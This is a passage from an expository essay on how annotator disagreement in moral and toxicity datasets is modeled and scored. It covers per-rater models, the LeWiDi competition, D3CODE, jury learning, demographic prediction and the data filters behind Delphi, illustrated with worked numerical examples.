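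On the message-reading item, Ana's output layer learns from her "not wrong" answer, and the other raters' layers learn from theirs. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) reports that the 2022 model did as well as or better than models trained on merged labels, and that the spread of its predictions served as a measure of uncertainty. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's comparison, the same design reduced the average gap in shares to about 22 points and reached a macro-F1 of 0.770.

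A model with a separate output layer for each rater suits datasets in which a few raters each label thousands of items. D3CODE has more than 4,000 raters with 40 items each, so most output layers would have very little training data. A rater who joins after training has no output layer. Other models avoid this by taking information about the rater, such as earlier labels or demographic traits, as an input.

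Researchers who only want to know whether people will disagree can train a model to predict that directly. Wan and colleagues did so on five datasets, including Social Chemistry 101 and the paired actions from SCRUPLES, and found that adding raters' demographic traits to the text improved the predictions. They then replaced the real raters with 28 invented combinations of gender and ethnicity. They attributed the disagreement to the text if the prediction hardly changed, and to the choice of raters if it changed a lot. This test measures the model's associations with those groups, so it is weak evidence about how their real members would answer.

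The Social Chemistry labels also need careful interpretation, because they record how many people a rater expects to agree with a rule. When five raters saw "It's okay to have abortion", three chose "controversial", one chose "common belief" and one thought people believe it only occasionally. If all five had chosen "controversial", the method would have recorded no disagreement about abortion.

### Scoring without one right answer

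Researchers can score these models on how well they predict the share of raters who chose each label, or on how well they predict each rater's own answers. A common measure for shares is the Manhattan distance between the predicted and observed shares, Σ |p(l) − q(l)|, which is 0 for a perfect match and 2 when the model puts all its probability on an answer nobody gave. The simplest measure for individual raters is the error rate, the fraction of labels the model gets wrong. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the message-reading item.

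| Prediction for the ten raters | Manhattan distance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten answer "wrong" | 0.6 | 30% |
| Three answer "not wrong", and they are the right three | 0 | 0% |
| Three answer "not wrong", but they are the wrong three | 0 | 60% |

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements competition, which used both kinds of score and drew entries from 15 teams. Its four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None was about morality, though the 2023 competition included hate speech and misogyny. For predicting individual raters' labels, the organizers' main baseline always guessed the most frequent label.

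| Dataset | Raters | Best system's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm, as a share of the scale | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Paraphrase, as a share of the scale | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| *VariErr NLI* | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

In the two datasets with four raters, each rater judged all 500 items and wrote explanations, and the best systems used these explanations. On the irony dataset, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. Crowdsourced moral datasets usually resemble the irony dataset, with many raters, few labels from each and no explanations. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new raters.

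The three best systems overall first predicted individual raters' labels, then added up those predictions to get the shares. Showing a large language model examples of a rater's earlier labels helped much more than describing the rater's demographics. Smaller models trained on the data sometimes gained more from demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity.

The organizers replaced cross-entropy, which earlier competitions had used, because research had found that it behaves in counterintuitive ways. For instance, a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy loss of 0.61 for a 70/30 item but 0 for a unanimous one. The Manhattan distance is 0 in both cases.

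But when each item has few raters, the Manhattan distance can favor predictions that overstate the majority. Suppose five raters are drawn at random from a population split 70/30. The median result is four to one, so a model minimizes its expected distance by predicting 80 percent instead of 70. Expected cross-entropy is lowest at the true share. The irony data average about five labels per item, and one team that trained its model to minimize the Manhattan distance tied for first place at predicting shares. Overstating majorities could explain part of such a result.

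### DICES and D3CODE

Most of these datasets originally had other purposes, but some researchers have recruited raters specifically to study disagreement. Aroyo and co-authors released DICES in 2023 to study how people differ on whether chatbot conversations are safe. Researchers tested spam filters on one part of it, DICES-350, in which 123 raters judged each conversation. With that many raters, if opinion is split 70/30, the share among the raters is typically off by only about 4 percentage points.

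*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 participants from 21 countries, with at least 500 from each of eight regions, and limited the share of any one gender and of the youngest adults. Each participant rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each of the 4,554 comments received labels from at least three people per region, or at least 24 in total. If opinion on a comment is split 70/30, an estimate of that split from 24 labels is typically off by about 9 points, and one from three labels in a single region by 26 points. The data are therefore better for comparing regions across many comments than for estimating how people in one region judge a single comment.

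The researchers chose comments in roughly the opposite way from ETHICS. They took all of them from two older datasets of comments rated for toxicity, and drew half mostly from the middle of the scale, where the original raters were likely to have disagreed. Another 40 percent mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation, and 10 percent expressed moral sentiment. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. Everyone could answer "I do not understand this message", which separates some misreadings from opinions.

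To find careless raters, Davani and colleagues hid five plainly inoffensive comments among the 40 and removed anyone who misjudged one. This check hardly tests moral opinion, but it misses raters who click "not offensive at all" every time without reading. Adding a few comments that everyone finds offensive would catch them.

### Raters' moral values and their labels

After rating the comments, the D3CODE participants answered a 36-item questionnaire on six moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, used the answers to study why offensiveness ratings differ between regions. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries, at 1.19, and lowest in Oceania and the East Asian region, at 0.80. Regional differences in concern for care and purity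 explained part of this variation. The differences in ratings were smaller, but remained, when participants had a definition of offensiveness.

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions. The 39.5 percent includes every lasting difference between people, such as a habit of using the top of the scale or of clicking without reading, so it doesn't quite support Davani and colleagues' conclusion that moral values matter far more than geography. The measured effect of moral values was modest. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for purity was 0.05. Even two extra points on care would change a rating by less than the gap between the highest and lowest regions.

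When the researchers grouped participants by their moral answers, none of the six resulting groups matched a region. Agreement was very low within these groups, between 0.07 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and no higher than 0.14 within regions. A model such as NUTMEG, which allows one correct answer per group, would therefore count many of these labels as errors under either grouping.

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 American workers on Mechanical Turk to label tweets sent to women in public life (*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*). They defined accuracy as agreement with expert labels, which three of the researchers had settled among themselves. In the first round, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts on 70 percent of tweets, right-leaning workers on 63 percent and centrists on 58 percent. Right-leaning workers marked 42 percent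 of tweets as hate speech, compared with 29 percent for left-leaning workers. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women need men's protection, also marked more tweets as hate speech and agreed less with the experts.

Workers who scored higher on moral integrity, which measures how much people value acting on their principles, also tended to be less accurate. The correlation was −0.48 in the first round and −0.55 in the second. A filter based on agreement with these experts would therefore have removed workers at different rates depending on their politics and moral outlook.

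Carelessness could explain some of these results. The second round offered five kinds of hate speech and one option for "not hate speech", so a worker who clicked at random would mark 83 percent of tweets as hateful. The experts marked only 36 percent of the whole set as hateful. Workers who described themselves as more conscientious marked fewer tweets as hateful and agreed more with the experts. The researchers excluded nine people who failed an attention check, but two such checks will miss some careless raters.

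Publishing every label cannot recover a view that a rater chose not to express. In interviews with nine other workers, several said they put the instructions above their own opinions because they wanted to be paid, and one called being subjective "a big no-no".

### A careless answer kept as a perspective

If a rater who answers "wrong" to every question stays in the dataset, a model with one output per rater will quickly learn to predict him perfectly. This lowers the model's average error, so researchers who use per-rater scores can have an incentive to keep him. A rater who clicks at random raises the average error, because no model can predict random answers. A model's accuracy on a rater is therefore poor evidence that the rater has a perspective.

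Basile and colleagues call it an open problem to separate subjectivity from error and inattention, and ask when this is possible. Perspectivists still need quality checks, such as plainly worded attention checks, that do not score raters by agreement on contested items. If the dataset keeps individual labels and someone later shows that Ben was not reading, users can delete his rows and retrain the model.

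### A view held by one rater

Ana's case is harder because keeping every label can't preserve a view that no rater in the sample holds. If 10 percent of people share her view of the messages, three raters chosen at random will include none of them 73 percent of the time.

When Ana is in the pool, her label survives as a 10 percent share or as an output of her own. But the shared network learns mostly from other people's answers, so it may not pick up the details that matter to her, such as whether the partner had been lying. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* found that per-rater models predict dissenters worse, which fits this explanation. The study covered 15 algorithms and 46 datasets, including Social Chemistry 101, and the result held when any one of the six families of algorithms was left out. Some of those dissenters may have been careless, since the study relied on each dataset's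 own quality control. It also did not test large language models that are given examples of a rater's past answers, the approach that won the 2025 competition, so newer systems may predict Ana's answers better.

The paper suggests that dataset makers who want better predictions could focus on guidelines that increase agreement. This is sensible for a task with a written rule, but in a survey of moral opinion it would raise the model's score by getting people like Ana to answer like everyone else.

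Predicting Ana's answer perfectly may not change the system's decision. If the system acts on the majority of its ten predicted labels, hers can matter only when the other nine are almost evenly divided.

### A sincerely racist judgment

Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Sap and co-authors compared raters' beliefs with their labels for toxic language. Conservative raters and those who scored higher on racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Many of these raters were presumably attentive and sincere, so their labels meet every condition that perspectivists usually set for keeping a label.

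Some of the labels may still be misreadings. A rater who does not know the dialect can mistake a friendly remark for an insult, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites evidence that telling raters about an author's likely dialect or race changes their judgments. Dataset makers could provide that context and ask again. A rater who still gives the same answer because they look down on the author is expressing a view that quality checks will not remove.

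Such a view is worth recording. Sap and co-authors could find the pattern only because they had individual labels linked to raters' beliefs. With majority labels alone, a classifier that deletes harmless posts by Black users would appear to have learned what toxicity is. Deleting the racist labels would also require someone to decide which raters are racist, and raters who expected this would learn to hide their opinions.

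A recorded label shows only that someone gave it, and a model that predicts how such a rater would judge a new post is still describing people. Removing a post or telling a user that it is harmless affects others, so it needs more justification than the fact that someone holds the opinion. Davani and colleagues take this position in *D3CODE*, writing that a group's tendency to find content offensive does not necessarily mean that moderation policies should differ for that group.

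Soft labels can unintentionally blur this distinction. Suppose 70 percent of raters call an anti-Black comment offensive and 30 percent do not, many of them because of racist beliefs. A platform removes comments when its model gives at least an 80 percent probability that they are offensive. A well-fitted model trained on the majority label gives a probability near 100 percent, so the platform removes the comment. A model trained on the share of raters who chose each label gives 70 percent, so the comment stays up. The racist raters have changed the outcome even though they were outvoted.

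Keeping disagreement can also protect a group that raters are prejudiced against. If 70 percent of raters wrongly call a harmless post in African American English toxic, the post is removed under the majority label but not under the soft label. Whether keeping disagreement helps or harms a targeted group therefore depends on which side the majority takes and how the platform handles disputed cases.

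A platform can keep the two steps apart by writing a rule for what it removes and using the recorded labels as evidence of how people will receive its decisions. If the rule prohibits demeaning people for their race, the platform can expect complaints from the 30 percent who see nothing wrong with the comment, but their view gives it no reason to leave the comment up. Anyone who keeps labels as a matter of procedure can give this reply. It is harder to give for someone who believes that correctness is relative to a group, because on that view the racist raters' label is correct for them, and the platform can say only that it has sided with a different group.

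## Jury learning

When raters disagree about whether a comment should be removed, a platform has to side with some of them, even if its dataset records the disagreement. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose making that choice explicit. Developers decide which people should judge an item, and in what proportions, and a model predicts how those people would vote. The researchers built and tested the method on toxic comments, so applying it to moral judgments in general is an extrapolation.

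### Predicting each juror's vote

Jury learning needs a model that can predict how any rater in the dataset would label a new text. Unlike a network with one output per rater, this model takes the rater as part of its input. Gordon and colleagues compare the task to predicting how a Netflix user will like a film, except that nobody has rated the new text yet, so the prediction has to rely on its wording. It takes four steps:

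1. A language model turns the text into a list of numbers.
2. The system adds a second list, learned for this particular rater, and further lists for the rater's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation.
3. A network combines the lists and picks up interactions between them, for example between a topic and a group.
4. The output is the score this rater would be expected to give. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual scores.

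The group lists let the model use information from similar people when a rater has labeled few items. The rater's own list captures how that person differs from those groups.

### A jury of twelve

Suppose raters score how wrong an action is from 0 (not wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and a developer counts an average of 2 or more as a verdict of "wrong". The item describes the woman who read her partner's messages. The dataset records whether a partner has ever deceived the rater, as Ana's former husband did, and whether a partner has ever read the rater's messages. The developer gives four jury seats to people whose partners deceived them, two to people whose messages a partner read, and six to people with neither experience.

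The program fills the seats by drawing raters at random from each group, then predicts each rater's score, rounded here for simplicity. It repeats this with a new jury that has the same allotment of seats.

| Group | Seats | First jury | Second jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner deceived them | 4 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Neither experience | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Partner read their messages | 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |
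| Average score | | 2.17 | 1.83 |

The first jury finds the woman's action wrong and the second does not. If three more juries average 2.08, 2.33 and 2.50, the median of the five averages is 2.17. The final verdict is therefore "wrong", and the developer can see that one jury in five disagreed. Gordon and colleagues draw 100 juries. Taking the median of the juries' averages limits the error if the model's predictions are far off for a few raters, but not if they are off in the same way for nearly all raters.

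For yes-or-no labels, each jury decides by majority vote instead. If a score of 2 or more counted as a vote for "wrong", the second jury would vote "wrong" by eight to four, although its average score is below 2. The developer therefore influences the verdict through the voting rule as well as the allocation of seats.

The jury's makeup can also vary by item. In one example, Gordon and colleagues keep six jurors fixed and give the other six seats to women if a tweet contains "#metoo", or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Their sample code checks for "#metoo" first, so if a tweet has both hashtags, all six seats go to women and none are reserved for Black jurors. A system that sorted items by topic could handle such overlaps better, but someone would still have to decide which groups have a stake in each topic.

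Finally, the developer can search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict, which Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury. If pₖ is the number of seats group k has now, p\*ₖ its number in the new jury and sₖ its average predicted score, the program minimizes

Σ (pₖ − p\*ₖ)²

while keeping 12 seats in total and requiring the new average, Σ p\*ₖsₖ / 12, to fall on the other side of the threshold. Suppose the three groups' average scores are 1, 2.5 and 3.5, in the order of the table. Moving one seat from the people whose messages a partner read to the people whose partners deceived them lowers the jury's average from 2.17 to 1.96 and reverses the verdict. A developer who learns this knows that the verdict depends on a single seat.

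### The test on toxic comments

The training data came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 17,280 Mechanical Turk workers rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five workers rated each comment, and each worker typically rated 20.

Gordon and colleagues held back 5,000 comments and compared their model with an ordinary classifier, which makes the same prediction about a comment for every rater. They also trained a version that used each rater's groups but not the rater's identity. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual scores.

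| Whose scores | Ordinary classifier | Groups only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters in the test | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Asian raters | 0.83 | | 0.62 |
| Black raters | 1.12 | | 0.65 |
| Raters drawn for the moderators' juries | 1.05 | | 0.62 |
| Average of ten raters of one comment | 0.41 | | 0.27 |

Knowing the raters' groups reduced the error by 0.09, and knowing the individuals reduced it by another 0.20. The full model was almost as accurate for Black raters as for Asian raters, while the ordinary classifier was much worse for Black raters. But the program could draw careless but predictable raters, such as Ben, for any jury whose seats they fit.

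In a second study, 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all of them active on Discord, read sample comments and then each composed a 12-seat jury for an imaginary platform. They could allot seats by gender, race and political affiliation. Gordon and colleagues excluded two juries because the moderators had used the option "other" to mean "anyone". They compared the remaining 16 with the dataset's "implicit jury", the average make-up of the people who had rated each comment. The implicit jury was 74 percent White.

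The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors, or about nine of the 12 seats, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. The second figure is so high because only about 1 percent of the dataset's raters identified as non-binary. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 percent of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about the comments whose decisions were reversed, compared with 37.2 percent for other comments.

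The 13.6 percent combines the effect of who sat on the juries with the effect of using a different model from the ordinary classifier. Running the new model with seats in the dataset's own proportions would separate the two. Kumar and colleagues' analysis gives some reason to think that the seats mattered less than the figure suggests. With other traits held constant, they found no significant difference between genders in how readily people called a random comment toxic, and only small differences by race and politics. How important religion was to a person and whether they were LGBTQ+ mattered much more, but the moderators could not allot seats by either. These are averages over all comments, though, and could hide larger differences on comments about a particular group.

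### Moral and preference data

Later work has applied similar methods to moral questions and to preferences between AI answers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses juries to choose among a language model's possible answers. Each juror is a small model that ranks the answers according to one person's preferences, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by giving them different weights on six moral concerns, such as equality, authority and purity. Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

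The four voting rules Freedman tested usually produced the same winner when all the jurors came from the same century. When the jury mixed centuries, the rules produced the same winner on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually elected one answer when only first choices counted and another under the Borda count, which gives an answer points for every rival a juror ranks below it. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, so the experiment shows how a mixed jury can behave but isn't evidence about real people's morals.

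Jury learning with real people depends on how well a model can predict an individual's moral verdicts. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how users of the forum "Am I the Asshole" would judge new stories, based on what they had written about themselves elsewhere on the forum. The researchers varied how many comments the model saw and how it chose them, and the best setting was right 71.4 percent of the time. About 70 percent of all the verdicts cleared the story's author, so a model that always predicted "not at fault" would have done almost as well. A jury of such predicted users would mostly repeat the forum's usual verdict.

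In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) recorded 32 trained raters as they chose between chatbot answers and later explained their choices aloud. Showing a language model examples of a rater's earlier judgments, together with other data such as these explanations, improved its predictions of that rater's choices by up to 9.9 percentage points. The explanations helped most. However, it was harder to predict the choices of raters who diverged from the consensus, for whom a jury makes the most difference.

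### Whether the weighting should be explicit

The main argument for jury learning is that combining labels always involves weighting the raters, whether or not anyone chooses the weights deliberately. A majority label gives each recruited rater one vote, so recruitment determines each group's share of the vote. The implicit jury in the toxicity data was 74 percent White because of who worked on Mechanical Turk and took the survey, not because anyone planned it. Preference training also uses a voting rule, though developers rarely mention it. Freedman cites a 2023 proof by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that the standard method implicitly combines raters' preferences by Borda count.

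The conclusion that the weighting should be explicit also depends on the premise that people can contest a choice more easily when they can see it. This is plausible, since a user whose post is removed can object to a jury with no women on it, but would have trouble objecting to a training set whose make-up is unknown.

One risk is that whoever composes the jury gains the power that the majority had. When the weighting is accidental, at least nobody has chosen the raters for their expected verdicts. Three of the moderators did consider verdicts, mentioning whether a group could be expected to call content toxic when other groups would. The search for a counterfactual jury could make this kind of selection easy, since a developer who dislikes a verdict can use it to find the smallest change to the jury that reverses the verdict.

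Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, letting the public try other juries, and allowing people to challenge the exclusion of jurors, as parties can in American courts. These measures are useful, but publication restrains a developer only if someone else can force a change. Setting the jury's composition before anyone sees a verdict would prevent the most direct manipulation.

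Drawing jurors at random from the platform's users is an explicit rule that leaves the developer no choice of jurors. But it would restore the majority's power over comments that target a minority, which most of the moderators wanted to avoid. Even with explicit weighting, a community has to decide whether it is more worried about bias in the majority or in whoever selects the jurors.

### How well demographics predict a person's labels

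Allotting jury seats by demographic group makes sense only if the groups judge differently. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much demographic traits help predict individual labels. They trained a language model on five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 American raters, on questions such as how polite an email is or how offensive a comment is. The model saw either the text alone or the text with one of three additions: the rater's age, gender, race and education; the rater's identification number; or both.

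For raters who also appeared in the training data, the four traits improved predictions, but the identification number improved them much more, and adding the traits to it made no substantial difference. For new raters, the traits were almost useless. The gains among known raters came mostly from people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test shared. The model had apparently used the traits to recognize individuals rather than to learn how groups judge. This could also explain part of the 0.09 improvement from groups in jury learning. Orlikowski and colleagues note that Gordon and colleagues never tested identities without demographics.

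*That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of canceling, found no statistically significant relationship between raters' demographic traits and their moral foundations. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that traits shape judgments of harm mainly in combination, which suggests that defining a jury seat by one trait is too crude. But the number of matching raters falls quickly as traits are combined. Only 54 of the 11,262 raters in Gordon and colleagues' test were conservative Hispanic men.

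Some results give more support for using demographics. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt the jury learning model and tested it on five datasets. It was often second best, but did much worse on the toxicity data, where Gordon and colleagues had reported good results. One possible reason is that only 40 percent of raters overlapped between training and test, so the model had to predict the ratings of many people it had not seen in training. Xu and colleagues' own model, which sends a text through different sub-networks depending on the rater's demographics, did best on the toxicity data. Demographics may therefore be more useful to a model designed around them.

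The best reply to the objection is that a jury doesn't need accurate predictions of individuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people labeled the same text. Demographic information hardly improved predictions for individuals but clearly improved predictions of average judgments. Averaging tends to cancel out personal differences but not differences shared by a group.

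Suppose a stricter group scores texts 0.3 points higher on average than another group, and scores within each group typically vary by 1 point. If one person from each group rates a text, the person from the stricter group gives the higher score only about 58 percent of the time. With 12 people from each group, the stricter group's average is higher about 77 percent of the time, and repeated draws make the difference clearer. But replacing a jury from one group with a jury from the other moves the expected average by only 0.3 points, so it changes the verdict only on items near the threshold.

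Demographic seats are thus defensible as a small correction to a jury's average, but one juror's predicted vote is weak evidence about that juror's group. Because demographic effects are weak, a developer who can choose jurors only by demographics also has limited power over the verdict. Seats based on relevant experience might have a larger effect. Kumar and colleagues found that having been a target of toxic content raised the odds of calling a comment toxic by a factor of 1.48. Choosing jurors by their past labels would have the largest effect, but would also make it easiest to select a verdict in advance.

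### Jurors who never agreed to serve

The people in the toxicity dataset earned $1 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. They agreed to rate 20 comments for research, but not to have a model predict their votes on comments they would never see. A defender can reply that an ordinary classifier also uses people's labels this way, and that jury learning at least reveals whose labels count. But a platform that announces "eight of 12 jurors agreed" claims an authority that a classifier's score does not have. It could earn some of that authority by asking raters for permission and letting them correct their predicted votes.

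Composing juries also requires personal information that attackers might recover from the data. Gordon and colleagues suggest telling future raters about this risk.

Predicted jurors don't deliberate. Gordon and colleagues say they borrow only group voting and juror selection from real juries. Some philosophers would abolish deliberation even in court, arguing that discussion makes jurors' judgments less independent and can make verdicts worse. This argument doesn't transfer well to predicted jurors, because one model produces all 12 votes. If it treats a sarcastic comment as sincere, it may do so for every juror.

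Deliberation also gives people a chance to change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes changes that come from experience and reflection, which an AI system should follow, from those caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. A juror modeled from old labels can't reflect on a new argument. Freedman's system regularly adds new jurors and retires older ones, which keeps the pool current but does not let any juror reconsider.

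As a practical compromise, real people can deliberate about the jury's seats, and the model can apply their decision to thousands of items. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* (2026) describes a comparable process, in which Brussels residents formed a citizen jury to discuss using AI to distribute electricity during brownouts. Gordon and colleagues similarly imagine an online community whose members try out different juries and agree on one.

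### People whom an earlier filter removed

A jury can include only people whose labels are in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues recruited adults living in the United States with an approval rating of at least 95 percent, and used an attention check and a question about the meaning of "toxic" to validate their responses. A jury drawn from this dataset therefore cannot include someone living in India, or a careful worker whose rating fell below 95 percent because past clients rejected unusual answers. Gordon and colleagues also had to drop an average of 4 percent of the moderators' seat descriptions because too few people in the dataset matched them.

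Predicting individuals' judgments can require another filter to ensure that the model has enough labels from each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) models people's choices in Moral Machine, a public survey of dilemmas about whom to save, and keeps only participants with between 100 and 500 responses. For a dataset of preferences between AI answers, it keeps only raters with at least 20 responses, which leaves 2,387 of more than 3,000.

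Missing views are harder to notice than missing groups. In the earlier example, a qualification test with two questions about privacy cut the share of raters who excuse the woman from 30 to 3 percent. A random jury of 12 would include at least one such rater about 99 percent of the time if drawn from the unscreened population, but only about 31 percent of the time if drawn from those who passed the test. Reserving seats for women or older people would not help, because those seats would go to women and older people who had passed the test.

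If an agreement filter had removed everyone with that view, every predicted juror would condemn the woman. The search for a counterfactual jury would then find no change in the jury's makeup that reverses the verdict, and a developer could mistake the filter's effect for moral consensus.

Labels generated by a language model are a poor substitute for those of missing jurors. Xu and colleagues had language models produce labels for people with given demographic traits and added these labels to the training data. This improved predictions on some datasets but not on others, and they advise against replacing real judgments with such labels. If dataset makers keep the labels of people they exclude, a developer can compose juries with and without those people.

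## What values the trained model absorbs

Four choices determine how raters' judgments become a model's answers: who is in the rater pool, which of their labels the dataset keeps, what target the model trains on, and what rule turns its predictions into a verdict. Most filters change the pool and the labels kept, while a jury changes the verdict rule. The training target and verdict rule can amplify or hide a filter's effect.

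### Different lessons from the same raters

In the eleven-rater example, seven raters with view A and a careless clicker answer "wrong" on the 50 divided items, while three raters with view B answer "not wrong". The table shows the share of "wrong" answers a well-fitted model would learn for those items by each route, and the result of applying two decision rules to that share.

| Route from raters to model | Share of "wrong" | If the system gives the likelier answer | If it condemns only at 80% or more |
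|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere raters only | 70% | Condemns | Does not condemn |
| No filter | 73% | Condemns | Does not condemn |
| Labels weighted by MACE competence | 86% | Condemns | Condemns |
| Raw-agreement cut-off of 75% | 100% | Condemns | Condemns |
| Majority labels | 100% | Condemns | Condemns |
| Jury with seats split equally between A and B | 50% | Tie | Does not condemn |

The clicker raises the share by only 3 points, but the agreement filter meant to deal with careless raters raises it by another 27. A consensus filter requiring 75 percent agreement would discard all 50 items, so the model would have to extrapolate from the items on which both views agree.

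If the system always gives the likelier answer, every method except the equal jury produces the same verdict, so someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell whether the dataset's makers had removed the B raters. With the 80 percent threshold, the filter determines whether the system condemns the action. A chatbot that picks its answers at random according to the learned probabilities would excuse the action in three of ten conversations if trained on labels from all the sincere raters, and in none if trained on majority labels.

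The 100 percent figure for majority labels assumes that all eleven people rate every item. Real datasets have fewer labels per item, and similar items can end up with opposite majority labels. Suppose a dataset has many similar privacy stories, each judged by five raters from a population in which 70 percent would answer "wrong" and 30 percent would not. About 84 percent of the stories would get a majority label of "wrong". Under a four-of-five consensus rule, that share would rise to about 94 percent of the stories kept. A model that can't tell the stories apart would learn these shares, which exaggerate the majority view but still leave some of the minority view.

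*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) reports that, on three datasets of subjective labels, models trained only on majority labels were less confident about items that raters had disagreed on more, even though the training data did not include the level of agreement. Some information about disagreement can therefore survive a majority vote. But confusing wording can also lower a model's confidence, so low confidence doesn't show that the model has learned what the minority thinks.

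### Delphi's inherited labels

Delphi, which answers free-form moral questions, shows how filters from several datasets can accumulate in one model. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, describe its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as a moral textbook for machines. They compiled its 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets instead of asking new raters to judge the items.

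Jiang, Hwang and colleagues updated their account in a 2025 journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, which gives the sizes of four of the five datasets. It omits the fifth, the paired actions from SCRUPLES, because they were used only for a comparison task that the article doesn't cover.

| Source | Judgments in the Norm Bank | Approximate share | What the source contributes |
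|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1.5 million | 89% | Rules of thumb by workers who passed a quiz and trial stage |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 9% | Stories with a moral and an immoral action, based on Social Chemistry |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | 2% | Social media posts labeled for offensiveness |
| ETHICS, short commonsense items | 21,000 | 1% | Scenarios that passed a four-of-five consensus rule |

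The researchers kept the good-or-bad labels from these datasets but rewrote much of the text. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". They also added context to actions and rephrased them as questions. These changes turned Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules into about 1.5 million examples, roughly five per rule. Since 137 workers produced the rules, each worker accounts for about 11,000 examples on average.

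The Norm Bank also reflects whatever selection shaped its sources. Jiang and colleagues note that they had no direct access to the original rater pools, so they could not have restored labels from people whom earlier screening had excluded.

The consensus rule in ETHICS directly affected only about 1 percent of the Norm Bank. Majority voting also had a limited effect, because most Social Chemistry rules had only one rater, as *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out. For most of Delphi's training data, the important filter was therefore the one that determined who could write rules. If two qualified workers wrote conflicting rules about privacy, both could enter the data without a vote to settle the disagreement, and training would push the model toward whichever view was more common in similar examples.

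Delphi's main result is a score of 92.8 percent on unseen examples. Three crowdworkers checked each of 1,000 answers, and the majority's view decided whether the answer counted as correct. The 2021 paper says that Delphi predicts the "correct judgment", while the journal version says that its predictions match crowdworkers' labels. The later wording is better because the test measures agreement with people much like those who supplied the training data.

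### The questionnaire audit

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır tested Delphi with three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. They expected its answers to resemble the views of young, English-speaking North Americans. People answer on scales of agreement, but Delphi only outputs good, bad or neutral. The researchers therefore reworded many of the statements several times and scored how consistently Delphi's answers supported each moral principle.

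The first questionnaire compares three kinds of moral concern. Delphi's answers gave most weight to autonomy (individual rights and freedom), then to divinity (purity and religious duty), and least to community. On the second, which covers the five moral foundations, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty lowest. The third measures two parts of utilitarianism. Delphi's answers fully supported giving everyone's welfare equal weight, but never supported harming someone for the greater good.

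Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality tends to mirror that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who they think supplied most of the labels. Liberals put care and fairness first, both in earlier research and among Ziems and colleagues' raters. In earlier research, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to endorse equal concern for everyone's welfare, and less likely to endorse harm for the greater good.

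The resemblance was weaker when the researchers tested whole stories. In five of them, people do something disgusting that harms nobody, such as eating the family dog after a car has killed it. People whose morality centers on autonomy are unlikely to condemn such acts, but Delphi called all five wrong. It also called 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Delphi approved of diverting a runaway streetcar to kill one person instead of five, although it had rejected that kind of tradeoff in the questionnaire.

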